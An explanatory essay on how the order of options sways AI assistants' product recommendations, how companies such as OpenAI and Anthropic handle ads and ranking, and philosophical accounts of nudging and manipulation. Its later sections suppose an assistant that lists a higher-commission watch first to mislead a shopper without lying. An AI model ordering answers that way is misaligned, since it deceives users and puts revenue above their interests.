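In a shuffle test, researchers give a model the same options in different orders and record what it picks each time. This measures model order bias, the effect of input order on the model's picks.

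Suppose a model compares watches A and B many times, with each watch first in half the trials:

| Input order | Model picks A | Model picks B |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| B first | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Average | 37.5% | 62.5% |

The model prefers B, which it picks in 62.5% of all trials. It also favours whichever watch comes first, which it picks in 75% of trials (the average of 62.5% and 87.5%). Without order bias, the first two rows would be identical. A researcher who tested only the first order would wrongly conclude that the model prefers A.

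These percentages follow from an example that *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) uses to separate preference from order. In that example, adapted to the watches, the model scores A at 5.0 and B at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. If nothing else affects the choice, the first watch always wins, by 5.2 to 5.1 when it is A and by 5.3 to 5.0 when it is B. Each watch then wins half the trials, as it would if the model scored them equally.

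The preference for B appears only when the model's choices are partly random. A setting called *temperature* controls how random a model's output is. In the example, a higher temperature adds a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first watch's score, which produces the percentages in the table.

If the model has no preference, picking the first watch just breaks a tie and doesn't hurt the shopper. If it prefers B, the order can make it recommend a watch that it rates lower. Yin and colleagues found signs of this when they asked three small models to compare CVs and to compare paint colours for a child's room. At the lowest temperature, the models almost always chose between similar colours by position. At a higher temperature, they showed a significant preference for particular colours in eight of the twelve combinations of model and colour quality, so in many of the apparent ties the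 models did prefer one colour.

When a model ranks a whole list, researchers can count how many pairs of items stay in the same order after a shuffle. Bito, Ren and He did this in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked films for users based on what they had liked before. They report Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Their average tau for shuffled lists of ten films was 0.71, which means that two rankings agreed on about 85% of pairs.

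Some of the disagreement is due to chance, because a model can give different answers to an identical prompt. Repeated rankings of one set of unshuffled lists agreed on 95% of pairs. The comparison is rough because the films in those lists differed somewhat, but it suggests that most of the disagreement came from the order.

### How large the bias is

Columbia Business School's *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025) describes experiments by Melanie Brucks and Olivier Toubia on GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. They gave the models three sets of items, such as countries, and asked whether the second or third set was more similar to the first. Across 5,447 prompts, the models chose the answer listed first 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased model. In a simpler version with 64,800 trials, the figure was 64.29%.

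Suppose a model sees every pair of answers in both orders. If it picks the same answer both times for 74% of the pairs and whichever is listed first for the other 26%, it will choose the first-listed answer 63% of the time (half of 74%, plus 26%). On this reading, order decided about a quarter of the comparisons. Labels also mattered, since the models chose an answer labelled "B" over one labelled "C" 74% of the time. A shuffle test therefore has to vary the labels separately from the order.

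These models are old, and comparing sets of countries isn't much like shopping. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) used a more realistic task and some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8. They asked twelve models to recommend one of five invented hotels to a traveller, and randomly varied the hotels' order, prices, guest ratings and other features. Each model made 3,024 choices.

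The models recommended the hotel listed second 2.1 percentage points less often than the one listed first. The gap was 2.4 points for the third hotel, 3.6 for the fourth and 3.7 for the fifth. Since five hotels average 20% each, the first was recommended about 22% of the time and the last about 19%. Baig and colleagues estimate that being listed first helped a hotel as much as cutting its price by $11.70 a night, and that raising its guest rating from 3.9 to 4.7 helped as much as a $126.40 cut.

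Most of the twelve models had almost no order bias, but Google's older Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. If every model counts equally, this one accounts for roughly three-quarters of the average advantage of coming first, so the average is a poor guide to what any one traveller would experience.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, OpenAI's GPT-4o acted as a shopper choosing between two products at a time, and it picked the first in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. A much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, picked the first in about 97% of trials, so it was hardly comparing the products.

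A gap of a few points is proportionally larger with five options than with two, so the last column below compares the first option's share with the average share of the others. The hotel figures are calculated from the published differences.

| Test | Options | First option's share | Share without order bias | First option compared with the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia Business School, older models | 2 | 63% | 50% | 1.7 times |
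| *A Cue's Hidden Price*, GPT-4o | 2 | 56.3% | 50% | 1.3 times |
| *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | About 97% | 50% | About 32 times |
| Baig and colleagues, twelve models | 5 | About 22% | 20% | 1.2 times |
| Baig and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 | About 41% | 20% | 2.8 times |

For comparison, the people who chose e-books from a chatbot's carousel picked the first book about 1.5 times as often as any other.

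### Why the sizes differ

The position an AI agent favours depends mostly on the model. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had AI agents buy from a mock shopping page with two rows of four products. All three main models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. If a product in the bottom right corner was bought 4.5% of the time, Claude would buy it about five times as often in the middle of the top row.

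The agents still favoured certain positions when they received the products as a plain text list, so page layout wasn't the only cause. In the list, Claude and GPT-4.1 favoured the first product and Gemini favoured the third. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top, so a test result may not hold after even a routine update to the same assistant.

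The bias is also stronger when little else about the options influences the model. GPT-4o picked the first product about 65% of the time when the only difference between two products was a sentence that barely influenced it. When two products were identical and cost the same, every model in *A Cue's Hidden Price* nearly always picked the first. That choice is harmless in itself, so the researchers raised the price of the first product to see when the models would switch. The models that were highly sensitive to price switched by the time it cost 3.2% more, but GPT-4o mini didn't switch until it cost 14% more. With two identical $200 watches, a buyer would overpay by about $6 at the first threshold and $28 at the second.

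The quality of the options can reverse the bias. In the comparisons of CVs and colours, models tended to favour the first option when all the options were good and a later one when they were weak. None of these studies tested whether this also holds for products. If it does, a runner with a small budget could get a different bias from one looking at expensive watches.

Order affects models' choices more when lists are longer. When Bito and colleagues reversed a list of ten films, Llama's two rankings agreed on about 84% of pairs, but with thirty films they agreed on only 74%. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested models on finding one right answer among 5 to 160 candidates. As the lists grew, the models picked more often from near the front and were less likely to find a right answer that came late. Adding irrelevant text didn't cause the same decline, so the difficulty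 seems to come from comparing many candidates rather than reading a long prompt.

When an assistant narrows thirty watches to four, the order of the long list may therefore help decide which watches make the short one.

### From the input to the finished answer

Models also often keep the order they are given. Schilcher, Karasin and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Positional Bias in Large Language Models*, asked twelve models to describe six topics, such as Albert Einstein and climate change, and tried all 720 orders. Most of the models described the topics in the order given. When they left a topic out, it was usually the last one. They also tended to write more about the first and last topics than about those in between.

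The researchers had asked the models to describe every topic, so the models had no particular reason to reorder them. A model has more reason to reorder its options when someone asks for the best watch. But if an assistant mostly keeps the order of its search results, a watch may come first in its answer because a search engine ranked it highly. That could be a good reason to put it first, but it doesn't mean the assistant compared the watches and found that one the best.

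All these tests also gave the model its options directly, so they don't show how much order bias remains in a finished product such as ChatGPT, which could shuffle its search results before the model reads them.

### Remedies

Telling a model to ignore position does little to reduce its position bias. Columbia Business School reports that telling models that order doesn't matter did not significantly reduce the bias. Allouah and colleagues gave their shopping agents a similar instruction, and products at the top kept their advantage both on the page and in the text list. Lin and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step made them more accurate but left much of their preference for early candidates in place.

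A better remedy is to ask the same question several times with the options shuffled and combine the answers. In the Columbia experiments, this reduced the first option's share to 50.01% for ChatGPT and 50.06% for Llama. In tests by Lin and colleagues with 160 candidates, combining shuffled runs raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on two sets of questions. Splitting the candidates into small groups and having the model compare the winners raised accuracy by about as much.

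Removing the advantage of coming first doesn't always reveal the better option. At the lowest temperature, the model in the watch example picks A when A comes first and B when B comes first. Combining the two answers gives each option one vote, even though the model rates B higher. Yin and colleagues suggest asking many times at a higher temperature, so that B's small advantage shows in the count.

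In another method, the model picks the best item, the software removes it from the list, and the model picks again from the rest. In Bito and colleagues' 2025 tests with thirty films, this raised the agreement between rankings of the original and reversed lists from 74% of pairs to about 85%, and placed more of the users' favourite films in the top five. But a more consistent ranking can be worse. With thirty books, the share of favourites in the top five fell from 53% to 44%.

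Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, compared several remedies using three small models. One was calibration, which measures how strongly a model favours each position and then corrects for it. These are the results for a small Llama model ranking 25 films, with the agreement calculated from the published tau:

| Method | Runs of the model per list | Pairs in the same order after a shuffle | Lists with a relevant film in the top five |
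|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1 | 82% | 56% |
| Combining three shuffles | 3 | 87% | 55% |
| Picking one at a time, with reshuffling | 25 | 91% | 56% |
| Calibration | Up to 10, plus a one-off set-up | 56% | 59% |

Without a remedy, this model favoured films near the end of the list. Calibration largely evened out the chances of films in different positions and most often put a relevant film in the top five, but its rankings changed far more from one shuffle to the next. Drawing watches from a hat, for example, gives every position the same chance but produces a new ranking each time. So a company that reports only that its assistant favours no position has not shown that a user would get the same recommendation if the input order changed.

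Companies might also avoid the most consistent method, picking one option at a time, because it took 25 runs of the model and each run had to wait for the one before. An assistant that needs only a top three could stop after three picks.

If a model scores each item alone, the order of the candidates can't influence it. In *Reasoning to Rank*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), at Tsinghua University and the Chinese technology company Tencent, trained a model to reason about whether one item at a time suits the user and give it a score. Software then sorts the items by score. The researchers report that in most comparisons the method ranked items as well as or better than the alternatives they tested.

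This method requires special training and a separate run for every item. The model also can't compare two watches directly, which may matter if a runner wants to know whether better battery life is worth another $50. If two watches get the same score, the software still has to put one first, at random or by some other rule.

None of these remedies helps if the best watch wasn't among the options the model received. A model that always chooses the most famous brand would also pass a shuffle test perfectly, and Zac and Gal found in simulations that chatbots lean towards established brands. Sellers can exploit weaknesses like these by adapting their product descriptions and web pages to what a model favours.

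### Asking the same question again

AI assistants also give different recommendations when they answer the same prompt again. The research firm SparkToro and Gumshoe.ai, a start-up that tracks how brands appear in AI answers, tested this by having 600 volunteers run nearly 3,000 prompts (Neerman, 2026, *AI brand or product recommendations are extremely inconsistent*). Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI search named the same brands less than 1% of the time when a prompt was repeated. The same brands appeared in the same order less than 0.1% of the time.

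An exact match is a strict standard. Suppose an assistant always names the same four watches and picks a fifth at random from ten others. Any two answers would share at least four watches, but all five would match only 10% of the time. Five watches can also be listed in 120 different orders, so if an assistant always named the same five but shuffled them, two answers would rarely match exactly.

When Fractl, a digital marketing agency, asked AI platforms the same question twice, about half of the recommended brands changed on several major platforms, ConsumerAffairs reports. The study covered 11,573 answers in 15 industries.

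Both studies come from companies with something to gain. Gumshoe benefits if marketers decide they need to track AI answers repeatedly, and Fractl benefits if businesses worry about whether assistants will mention them. But not all of SparkToro's results help people who sell tracking. According to Search Engine Land, SparkToro concluded that a brand's rank in AI answers is too unstable to be worth tracking, though the share of answers that mention the brand may still be informative.

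Recommendations were more stable in the hotel tests. Baig and colleagues retested Claude and Gemini models by giving them the same five hotels in the same order five times, and each made the same choice every time. This suggests that much of the variation in everyday recommendations comes from other parts of the process, such as different search queries or results. Choosing one of five fully described hotels also leaves less room for variation than naming brands in response to an open question.

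Variation isn't necessarily a fault. If six watches suit a runner about equally well, an AI that names different ones on different days spreads the sales among them and does her little harm. Variation matters more when the options differ in quality, or when she assumes the AI chose the first one carefully. Even a nearly random order could affect what she buys, as it did for the e-book readers.

Each user sees only one of the many answers the assistant could have given. Suppose 100 runners ask the same question, and the assistant lists Garmin first for 40 of them, Coros for 35 and Polar for 25. Each runner sees one brand at the top, usually with convincing reasons for choosing it, and doesn't know that most of the others saw a different one. The reasons won't reveal the influence of order either. In the hotel tests, no more than 0.7% of the models' explanations mentioned a hotel's position,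 even though position affected some of the choices.

A Fractl executive told ConsumerAffairs that for big purchases she would repeat the question or try other models. Doing so would show the runner how much the recommendations vary. But if Garmin comes first three times in a row, that shows only that the assistant is consistent, since the same bias could have put it there each time.

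## What AI companies say about ranking, advertising and steering

A runner who asks ChatGPT three times which watch to buy still can't tell whether Garmin paid to be listed first. To judge that, she relies mostly on what OpenAI has published about how it chooses products, where it shows ads and what its models may promote. But a company could keep a promise to exclude advertisers from its answers and still list first whichever watch earns it the largest commission.

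### Products and merchants in ChatGPT

On its shopping help page, OpenAI says that product results are not ads, but it does not say how much weight it gives each factor it uses to select them.

OpenAI's criteria for ranking merchants also leave a lot unspecified. Suppose three merchants have the same watch in stock. The manufacturer charges $210, a large retailer $200 and a small shop $190. The criteria include price and whether the merchant made the product, so ChatGPT could put either the small shop or the manufacturer first. If the manufacturer comes first, the runner will typically see $210 in the initial answer. She may find the $190 offer, possibly labeled "Best price", only when she opens the product's details.

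In 2025, soon after ChatGPT began showing products, Search Engine Land reported that outside data providers largely determined the order of merchants. ChatGPT didn't re-rank them by price, shipping or return policy. OpenAI now includes price in its own criteria and expects to tailor the order more closely to each user. Two people looking for the same watch may then see different shops first, which will make the ranking harder for outsiders to check.

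When OpenAI launched shopping results in ChatGPT in April 2025, it said it accepted no payment for placing products and earned no commission on purchases, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT one-ups Google AI-driven shopping suggestions*. Since dropping checkout inside ChatGPT, it has sought retailers' advertising budgets rather than a cut of their sales, according to Digiday's *OpenAI makes it easier to run shopping ads in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's list of criteria for ranking merchants doesn't include payment or checkout, but OpenAI introduces the list with "factors like", so there may be other criteria.

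OpenAI has published two versions of its shopping help page. In one, OpenAI says that ChatGPT selects products independently and that no OpenAI partnership influences the results. In the other, OpenAI says only that the results are not ads and refers readers to its selection criteria. Both versions give the time of their last update only as a number of hours ago, so a shopper who compares them can't tell which one applies, and the difference doesn't prove that OpenAI withdrew the promise about partnerships.

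Even under the stronger wording, partnerships can still affect what ChatGPT recommends. OpenAI says that Shopify's data helps products appear "more accurately and completely" in conversations. If ChatGPT has the price, stock and battery life of one retailer's watch but only a vague web page about another's, it may recommend the first because it has more information about it. The partnership would then have helped the retailer even though it hadn't paid for a position.

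OpenAI makes a similar promise about shopping research, a ChatGPT feature that reads retailers' product pages and cites them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT shopping research* says the results are "organic", meaning unpaid, and avoid low-quality sites. OpenAI tells merchants who want to make sure they can appear to follow an "allowlisting" process, so a good shop could be missing for a technical reason.

### Ads below ChatGPT's answers

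In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads anyway, and started in the United States on 9 February. By 11 August it had also launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The February test covered logged-in adults on the free plan and Go, the cheapest paid plan. OpenAI said it would keep ads away from topics such as health and politics.

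Altman promised that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*. OpenAI says it labels ads as sponsored and separates them visually from the answer. A runner might read an answer that names four watches and then see an ad for a fifth. If OpenAI keeps its promise, the ad doesn't affect which four watches the answer names or their order.

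Money does help decide which ad she sees. OpenAI uses a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction", according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, and recommends that advertisers who pay per click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5. In a common version of this kind of auction, the software multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. Suppose two watch brands compete for the place below the runner's answer:

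| | Bid per click | Relevance | Bid × relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand A | $3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Brand B | $4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Brand A wins and pays $2.50 per click, the price at which its total equals Brand B's ($2.50 × 0.8 = 2.0). If Brand B raises its bid to $5, its total rises to 2.5 and it wins, even though its ad is less relevant. When the test began, OpenAI said it would show the most relevant ad first. In an auction like this one, that is true only if no advertiser with a less relevant ad bids enough to overtake it.

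Ads in ChatGPT have also come to look more like its product results. OpenAI introduced a sponsored carousel in the summer of 2026, according to Digiday's *OpenAI brings product carousels to ChatGPT ads*. The carousel appears at the bottom of the conversation and so far shows products from one retailer at a time. A runner shopping for a watch could see one row that ChatGPT selected for her and, further down, another that a retailer paid for. In September, OpenAI opened its ads to companies that advertise through Amazon, according to Hale's *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal* (2026).

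Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* describes ChatGPT's ads as "barely-distinguished", because only a grey background and the word "Sponsored" set them apart. The coloured background of Google's search ads faded to white over the years, and their label shrank to the small word "Ad". OpenAI could also make its label less noticeable without breaking its promise to have one. Labels may have little effect anyway, since in the e-book experiment they didn't significantly reduce the number of people who chose a promoted book.

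OpenAI reported in March that the ads in ChatGPT had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. These results suggest that the ads don't annoy people much, but they aren't evidence that the answers are independent of advertisers. Users could go on trusting ChatGPT even if advertisers did influence it, because they see only one answer and have nothing to compare it with. People may also leave an ad alone because they haven't noticed it.

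On 16 September 2026, OpenAI announced a test of its newest ad format, Sponsored Agents, in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Clicking on an ad starts a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. The promise that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers gives the runner little protection once she is talking to a watch brand's agent. In the e-book experiment, persuasive wording had a much larger effect than first place, so this conversation could affect her choice more than the ad that led to it.

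### What OpenAI allows its models to promote

OpenAI's broader rules on steering are in its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document about how its models should behave. The version of 27 October 2025 forbids models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal of their own. Neither users nor developers (the companies that build products on OpenAI's models) can override this "root" rule.

In OpenAI's example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan for coding hints and help with emails. The model should compare the plans and mention that the free one may be enough. Telling the user to "definitely upgrade" would break the rule, but OpenAI allows the model to recommend a paid plan when it clearly fits the user's goals.

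The rule is much looser for a shop that builds its own assistant. In another example, a store called Acme instructs the model not to bring up other stores and to steer customers towards Acme's products. When a customer asks for a competitor's product, OpenAI considers it correct for the model to decline and offer Acme's alternatives. A runner shopping on Acme's website probably expects this, as she would from a sales assistant, but she may be using the same model that compares every brand for her in ChatGPT.

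OpenAI also wants its models to avoid "steering users with an agenda", according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that objectivity is a default that only an explicit instruction can override. That instruction could come from a developer like Acme or, in ChatGPT, from a system message, an instruction that OpenAI adds to a conversation and the user may never see. OpenAI has therefore promised never to use system messages in ChatGPT to "intentionally compromise objectivity". It has also said that it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit rather than for revenue.

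The promise about system messages matters because models will promote things when instructed to, as they did in the e-book experiment. OpenAI's decision not to give ChatGPT such instructions therefore protects the runner more than any tendency of the model to refuse them.

Because of the word "intentionally", the promise doesn't cover order bias in the model. If ChatGPT recommends a watch because it came first in the search results, the answer isn't objective, but nobody at OpenAI compromised it on purpose. OpenAI also says the Spec describes the model, not the whole product, so a model could follow the Spec perfectly and still receive a poor selection of watches.

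OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. In March 2026 it released a set of tests called Model Spec Evals and reported that newer models comply better, though part of the improvement comes from testing older models against rules written after they were trained. The tests use a small number of examples to cover as many of the Spec's rules as possible. There may be enough examples to catch a model that pushes the paid plan, but there are far too few to detect a bias that raises a product's share of recommendations from 20% to 24%.

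### Companies with and without ads

Anthropic has taken the opposite position on advertising. Its *Claude is a space to think*, published on 4 February 2026, promises that Claude will remain free of ads. Under that promise, users won't see sponsored links beside their conversations, advertisers won't influence Claude's answers, and the answers won't include product placements that users didn't ask for. Anthropic says it wants Claude to act "unambiguously in our users' interests". Vice's *Anthropic says Claude stays ad free* also quotes the company as arguing that ads which influence a model's responses raise a problem that ads in a list of search results don't.

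Anthropic promoted its pledge to keep Claude ad-free with a Super Bowl commercial in which a "therapist" gives bland advice and then pitches a paid dating app, according to Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026). The commercial targeted OpenAI, but it shows an ad inside the advice, which OpenAI says it won't allow. The two companies disagree about whether a separate, labelled ad belongs below the answer.

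Axios reports that Anthropic relies on revenue from businesses instead, including at least $1 billion from Claude Code and Cowork. Without advertisers, it has less reason to favour one watch over another. But the pledge doesn't cover how Claude should order the watches it recommends, and an earlier Claude model favoured certain positions in a shopping test even though no one had paid for them.

Google sells ads in AI Overviews and AI Mode, and Microsoft sells them in its assistant Copilot, according to *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), a guide for marketers. Both companies draw these ads from campaigns that advertisers already run, so a watch brand can appear there without setting up a separate campaign. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, no longer sells ads. That removes one way for a brand to pay for attention, but like Anthropic's pledge, it doesn't explain why one source or product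 comes before another.

### What an outsider could check

OpenAI and Anthropic have made the most specific promises, and they can be compared on four points:

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking criteria | Named for products and merchants, but without weights | Not part of the advertising pledge |
| Paid influence on answers | Ruled out | Ruled out, including unrequested product placements |
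| Sponsored items | Labelled and placed below the answer | None allowed |
| What an outsider can see | Whether ads carry a label and where they appear | Whether any sponsored links appear |

The last row covers only what is visible on the screen. A screenshot can show an unlabelled ad, but not whether payment changed the order of four watches in an answer. SparkToro's volunteers almost never got the same list of brands twice, so a watch that moves from third place to first may have moved by chance.

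A watch brand could help researchers test OpenAI's promise by running its ChatGPT ads only in randomly chosen weeks. The researchers would ask the same shopping questions every week and count how often the brand appeared in the answers and how often it came first. If the brand normally came first in 20% of answers, they would need about 1,700 answers from weeks with the ads and 1,700 from weeks without them to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 24%.

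The brand would have to leave its product data unchanged throughout. Digiday reports that retailers can now generate ads from the same catalogue that ChatGPT uses for its unpaid results. If a retailer tidied up its catalogue for an ad campaign, its watches might appear in more answers even though the payment had no influence.

Researchers could also test whether ChatGPT answers people differently when it can show them ads. OpenAI lets people on the free plan turn off ads in exchange for fewer messages a day, so researchers could set up several hundred free accounts, turn off ads in a random half, and ask every account the same questions. Comparing free users with subscribers wouldn't be reliable, because the two groups may be using different models.

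Neither test would detect a change that OpenAI made for everyone. Digiday reports that the company is aiming for $2.5 billion in advertising revenue in 2026 and more than $100 billion by 2030. Suppose it found that people click on more ads when an answer names three watches instead of four, and shortened all its answers for that reason. No advertiser would have paid to remove the fourth watch, and accounts with and without ads would get the same three. This would break OpenAI's commitment to put the user's benefit before revenue, but an outsider would need the company's internal records of why it changed the answers to prove it.

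## Whether the order of options can mislead or manipulate

Even if no advertiser influences an assistant's answers, a runner may still buy the wrong watch because it came first. The case for holding the company responsible has three premises:

1. An assistant that names several options has to put them in some order.
2. The order changes what some people choose.
3. A company that knowingly sets the order is answerable for its effect on those choices.

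"Answerable" here means that the company owes its users a good reason for the order, not that it has done something wrong. A runner's request to see watches listed by battery life is a good reason.

### Whether an assistant can avoid choosing an order

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler made the best-known argument that choice architecture is unavoidable. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003) describes a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She has to arrange the food in some order. She could put the food she thinks is best for customers first, arrange the dishes at random, try to make customers as obese as possible, or give them what they would choose on their own. The last option is difficult because, if customers' choices depend on the order, they may have had no settled preference beforehand.

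Unlike a cafeteria, an assistant could shuffle the watches for every user. Each runner would still see them in some order, but no brand would gain overall. Sunstein and Thaler doubt that anyone would want a random order in a cafeteria. Shuffling makes more sense when five watches suit a runner about equally well than when the assistant knows that one is better. If first place raised a watch's share of choices from 20% to 26.8%, as it did for the e-books, shuffling would lead about seven fewer runners in every 100 to choose the best watch than if it were always listed first.

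A table makes it easier to compare prices and battery life, but one watch still gets the top row. Sorting the rows alphabetically is easy to explain, though it always favours the same brands.

The assistant could also ask the runner a question, such as whether she cares more about battery life or weight, and base the order on her answer. But Sunstein and Thaler point out that requiring people to choose also influences them, and that many would rather not choose. They cite research on American retirement plans in which initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86% when employers enrolled workers automatically. When workers were required to decide, more enrolled than when they were left out by default, but fewer than when they were enrolled automatically. A runner who asked which watch is best may also want an answer rather than a question.

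None of these alternatives removes order, so the first premise holds for any answer that names several options. But Sunstein and Thaler draw a stronger conclusion, that a form of paternalism is unavoidable. They call a policy paternalistic if it attempts to influence people's choices in a way that will make them better off. Some influence may be unavoidable, but it doesn't have to be an attempt to make people better off. A director who shuffles the dishes isn't trying to improve anyone's diet, and an assistant that sorts watches by battery life on request isn't trying to steer the user toward a better choice.

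Unlike the cafeteria's customers, the runner has also told the assistant something about what she wants. If she asks for the longest battery life under $300, the assistant can follow that preference. Sunstein and Thaler's doubt applies better to a runner who has never thought about whether an extra ten hours of battery life is worth a heavier watch. The assistant can't simply follow her preference, because the order she sees may help form it.

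### How much a small effect matters

The second premise is less certain in chat than in a long list of hotels, because the advantage of being first in the e-book carousel could be as small as 2.5 percentage points. The cafeteria example is a thought experiment, so it adds no evidence. *Choice Architecture*, by Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, also presents as hypothetical its version, in which schoolchildren eat more of the foods at the beginning and end of the line.

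The jump from 49% to 86% in the retirement plans is real, but it came from a default, which applies when someone does nothing. A runner who does nothing doesn't end up with the first watch listed, so the jump is a poor guide to how much the order of options affects choices.

Even a small effect adds up when many people use the same assistant. If a million people ask about watches and the order changes what 2.5% of them choose, 25,000 people will choose a different watch. None of them could prove it, since each might have chosen that watch anyway. But the company that runs the assistant can estimate the total, and it sets the rule for ordering the options.

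How much this matters depends on how much the watches differ. If they are about equally good, the 25,000 buyers lose little, although the order still moves sales from one manufacturer to another. If the first watch is overpriced, they all overpay because the company listed it first. A company therefore needs a better reason for its order when the options differ more in quality or price.

### Foreseeing an effect and aiming at it

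The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch accept that people's choices are often flawed even when nobody is trying to shape them. But they argue that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another". *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* (Pedersen, 2022) quotes this passage and argues against their view.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) supports their point with an example. Jones is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other. He sees a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. Jones isn't excused just because some bumping was unavoidable. Likewise, a company isn't excused for listing first the watch it most wants to sell just because some watch has to come first.

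A company can foresee that the first watch on its list will sell better without intending that result. One way to test for intent is to ask whether the company would still have a reason for its order if position had no effect on what people chose. A company that sorts watches by battery life at a customer's request would, because a sorted list is easier to use, but one that sorts them by commission would not, because it chose that order to influence sales.

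Hausman and Welch's objection is a good reply to anyone who uses inevitability to defend deliberate steering, but it doesn't defeat the third premise, which requires only that the company knows what it is doing. Suppose a company's own tests show that its model favours whichever watch the search engine returned first, and that shuffling the search results would be easy. If the company leaves the bias in place, it has decided to let the effect continue and should be able to say why, even though it isn't imposing its will on anyone.

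An assistant can also order options deliberately without imposing on the user, as when the runner asks for the lightest watches first and the assistant lists them that way.

It may also be impossible to influence people by reasons alone. In another passage quoted in Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, Hausman and Welch concede that an argument may succeed because of a soft smile or an aura of authority. They still see a "huge difference in aim and attitude" between trying to persuade someone and trying to shape her choice. With an AI assistant, that difference can be hard to see from outside, because two companies with opposite aims could show the runner the same list.

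### True statements in a misleading order

Suppose the runner asks which of three watches is best for a marathon. The assistant scores watch B well above the others, but the company earns more from watch A. The assistant replies: "Watch A has a bright screen and a comfortable strap. Watch B has the longest battery life. Watch C is the lightest." Every sentence is true, but the runner buys watch A because it was listed first and she thinks that means the assistant recommended it.

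The assistant hasn't lied, but it may have deceived her. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes lying, which is asserting something false, from deceiving, which is making someone believe something false. Whether the assistant deceived her therefore depends on what she concluded from its sentences as well as on the sentences themselves.

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how people can convey something without saying it. He called this *conversational implicature*. In his best-known example, a teacher writing a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job says only that the student's English is excellent and that he attends tutorials regularly. A reader assumes that the teacher is trying to be helpful and would have praised the student's philosophy if he could, so she concludes that the student isn't much good at it.

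Grice thought listeners expect speakers to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear, and he counted being orderly as part of being clear. Order often carries meaning in ordinary speech. "They got married and had a child" suggests a different order of events from "They had a child and got married", though both report the same two events.

The runner can reason in a similar way. She asked which watch is best, and she assumes the assistant is trying to tell her. No sentence in the reply names the best watch, so she looks for another clue. People asked for the best of something usually start with the one they would choose, and the assistant started with watch A, so she concludes that it recommends watch A.

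How strongly first place suggests this depends on the question. If she had asked which companies make running watches, the first name would tell her very little. Numbering the watches or putting them under the heading "Top picks" would make the suggestion stronger. Grice held that speakers can cancel any conversational implicature, and the assistant can cancel this one by saying that the watches are in no particular order or that the cheapest comes first. If it says the cheapest comes first when it doesn't, it has made a false statement that she can check against the prices.

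Someone could reply that a writer claims nothing by the order of items in prose, since every text has to mention something first. A writer might begin with the cheapest watch, the best known or the easiest to describe, and two reviewers who agree about every watch could discuss them in different orders. If the runner complains that the assistant told her watch A was best, the company can truthfully answer that it didn't. She might even have chosen watch A because she stopped reading after the first sentence, in which case she inferred nothing from the order.

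This is a good argument that the assistant didn't lie, but it doesn't show that the order can't mislead. The assistant could have put a watch other than A first. The teacher could also truthfully say that he never called his student a poor philosopher, but his reference would still convey that. A runner who has asked for the best watch will much more naturally take first place to mean "this is the one I recommend" than "this is the easiest to describe".

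Some people seem to read first place this way, since the students trusted Google's ranking over their own judgement, but it would take research to find out how many.

Grice was also writing about speakers who mean something by what they say. A language model may not mean anything by the order of its options, but the runner can be just as wrong about which watch it rated highest. If the company knows that users read the order as a ranking, it can't excuse a misleading order by saying that the model had no intentions.

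### Three accounts of manipulation

An answer can mislead by mistake, but most accounts of manipulation require some kind of intention. Philosophers disagree about what else manipulation requires, and three of their accounts differ on when the order of recommendations counts as manipulation.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, which means influencing someone's decision in a way that she isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of, and intending the influence to stay hidden. In their example, the graphic health warnings on cigarette packs aren't manipulative, because smokers can easily work out what they are for. But the same pictures would be manipulative if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce them so that people would drink instead of smoke.

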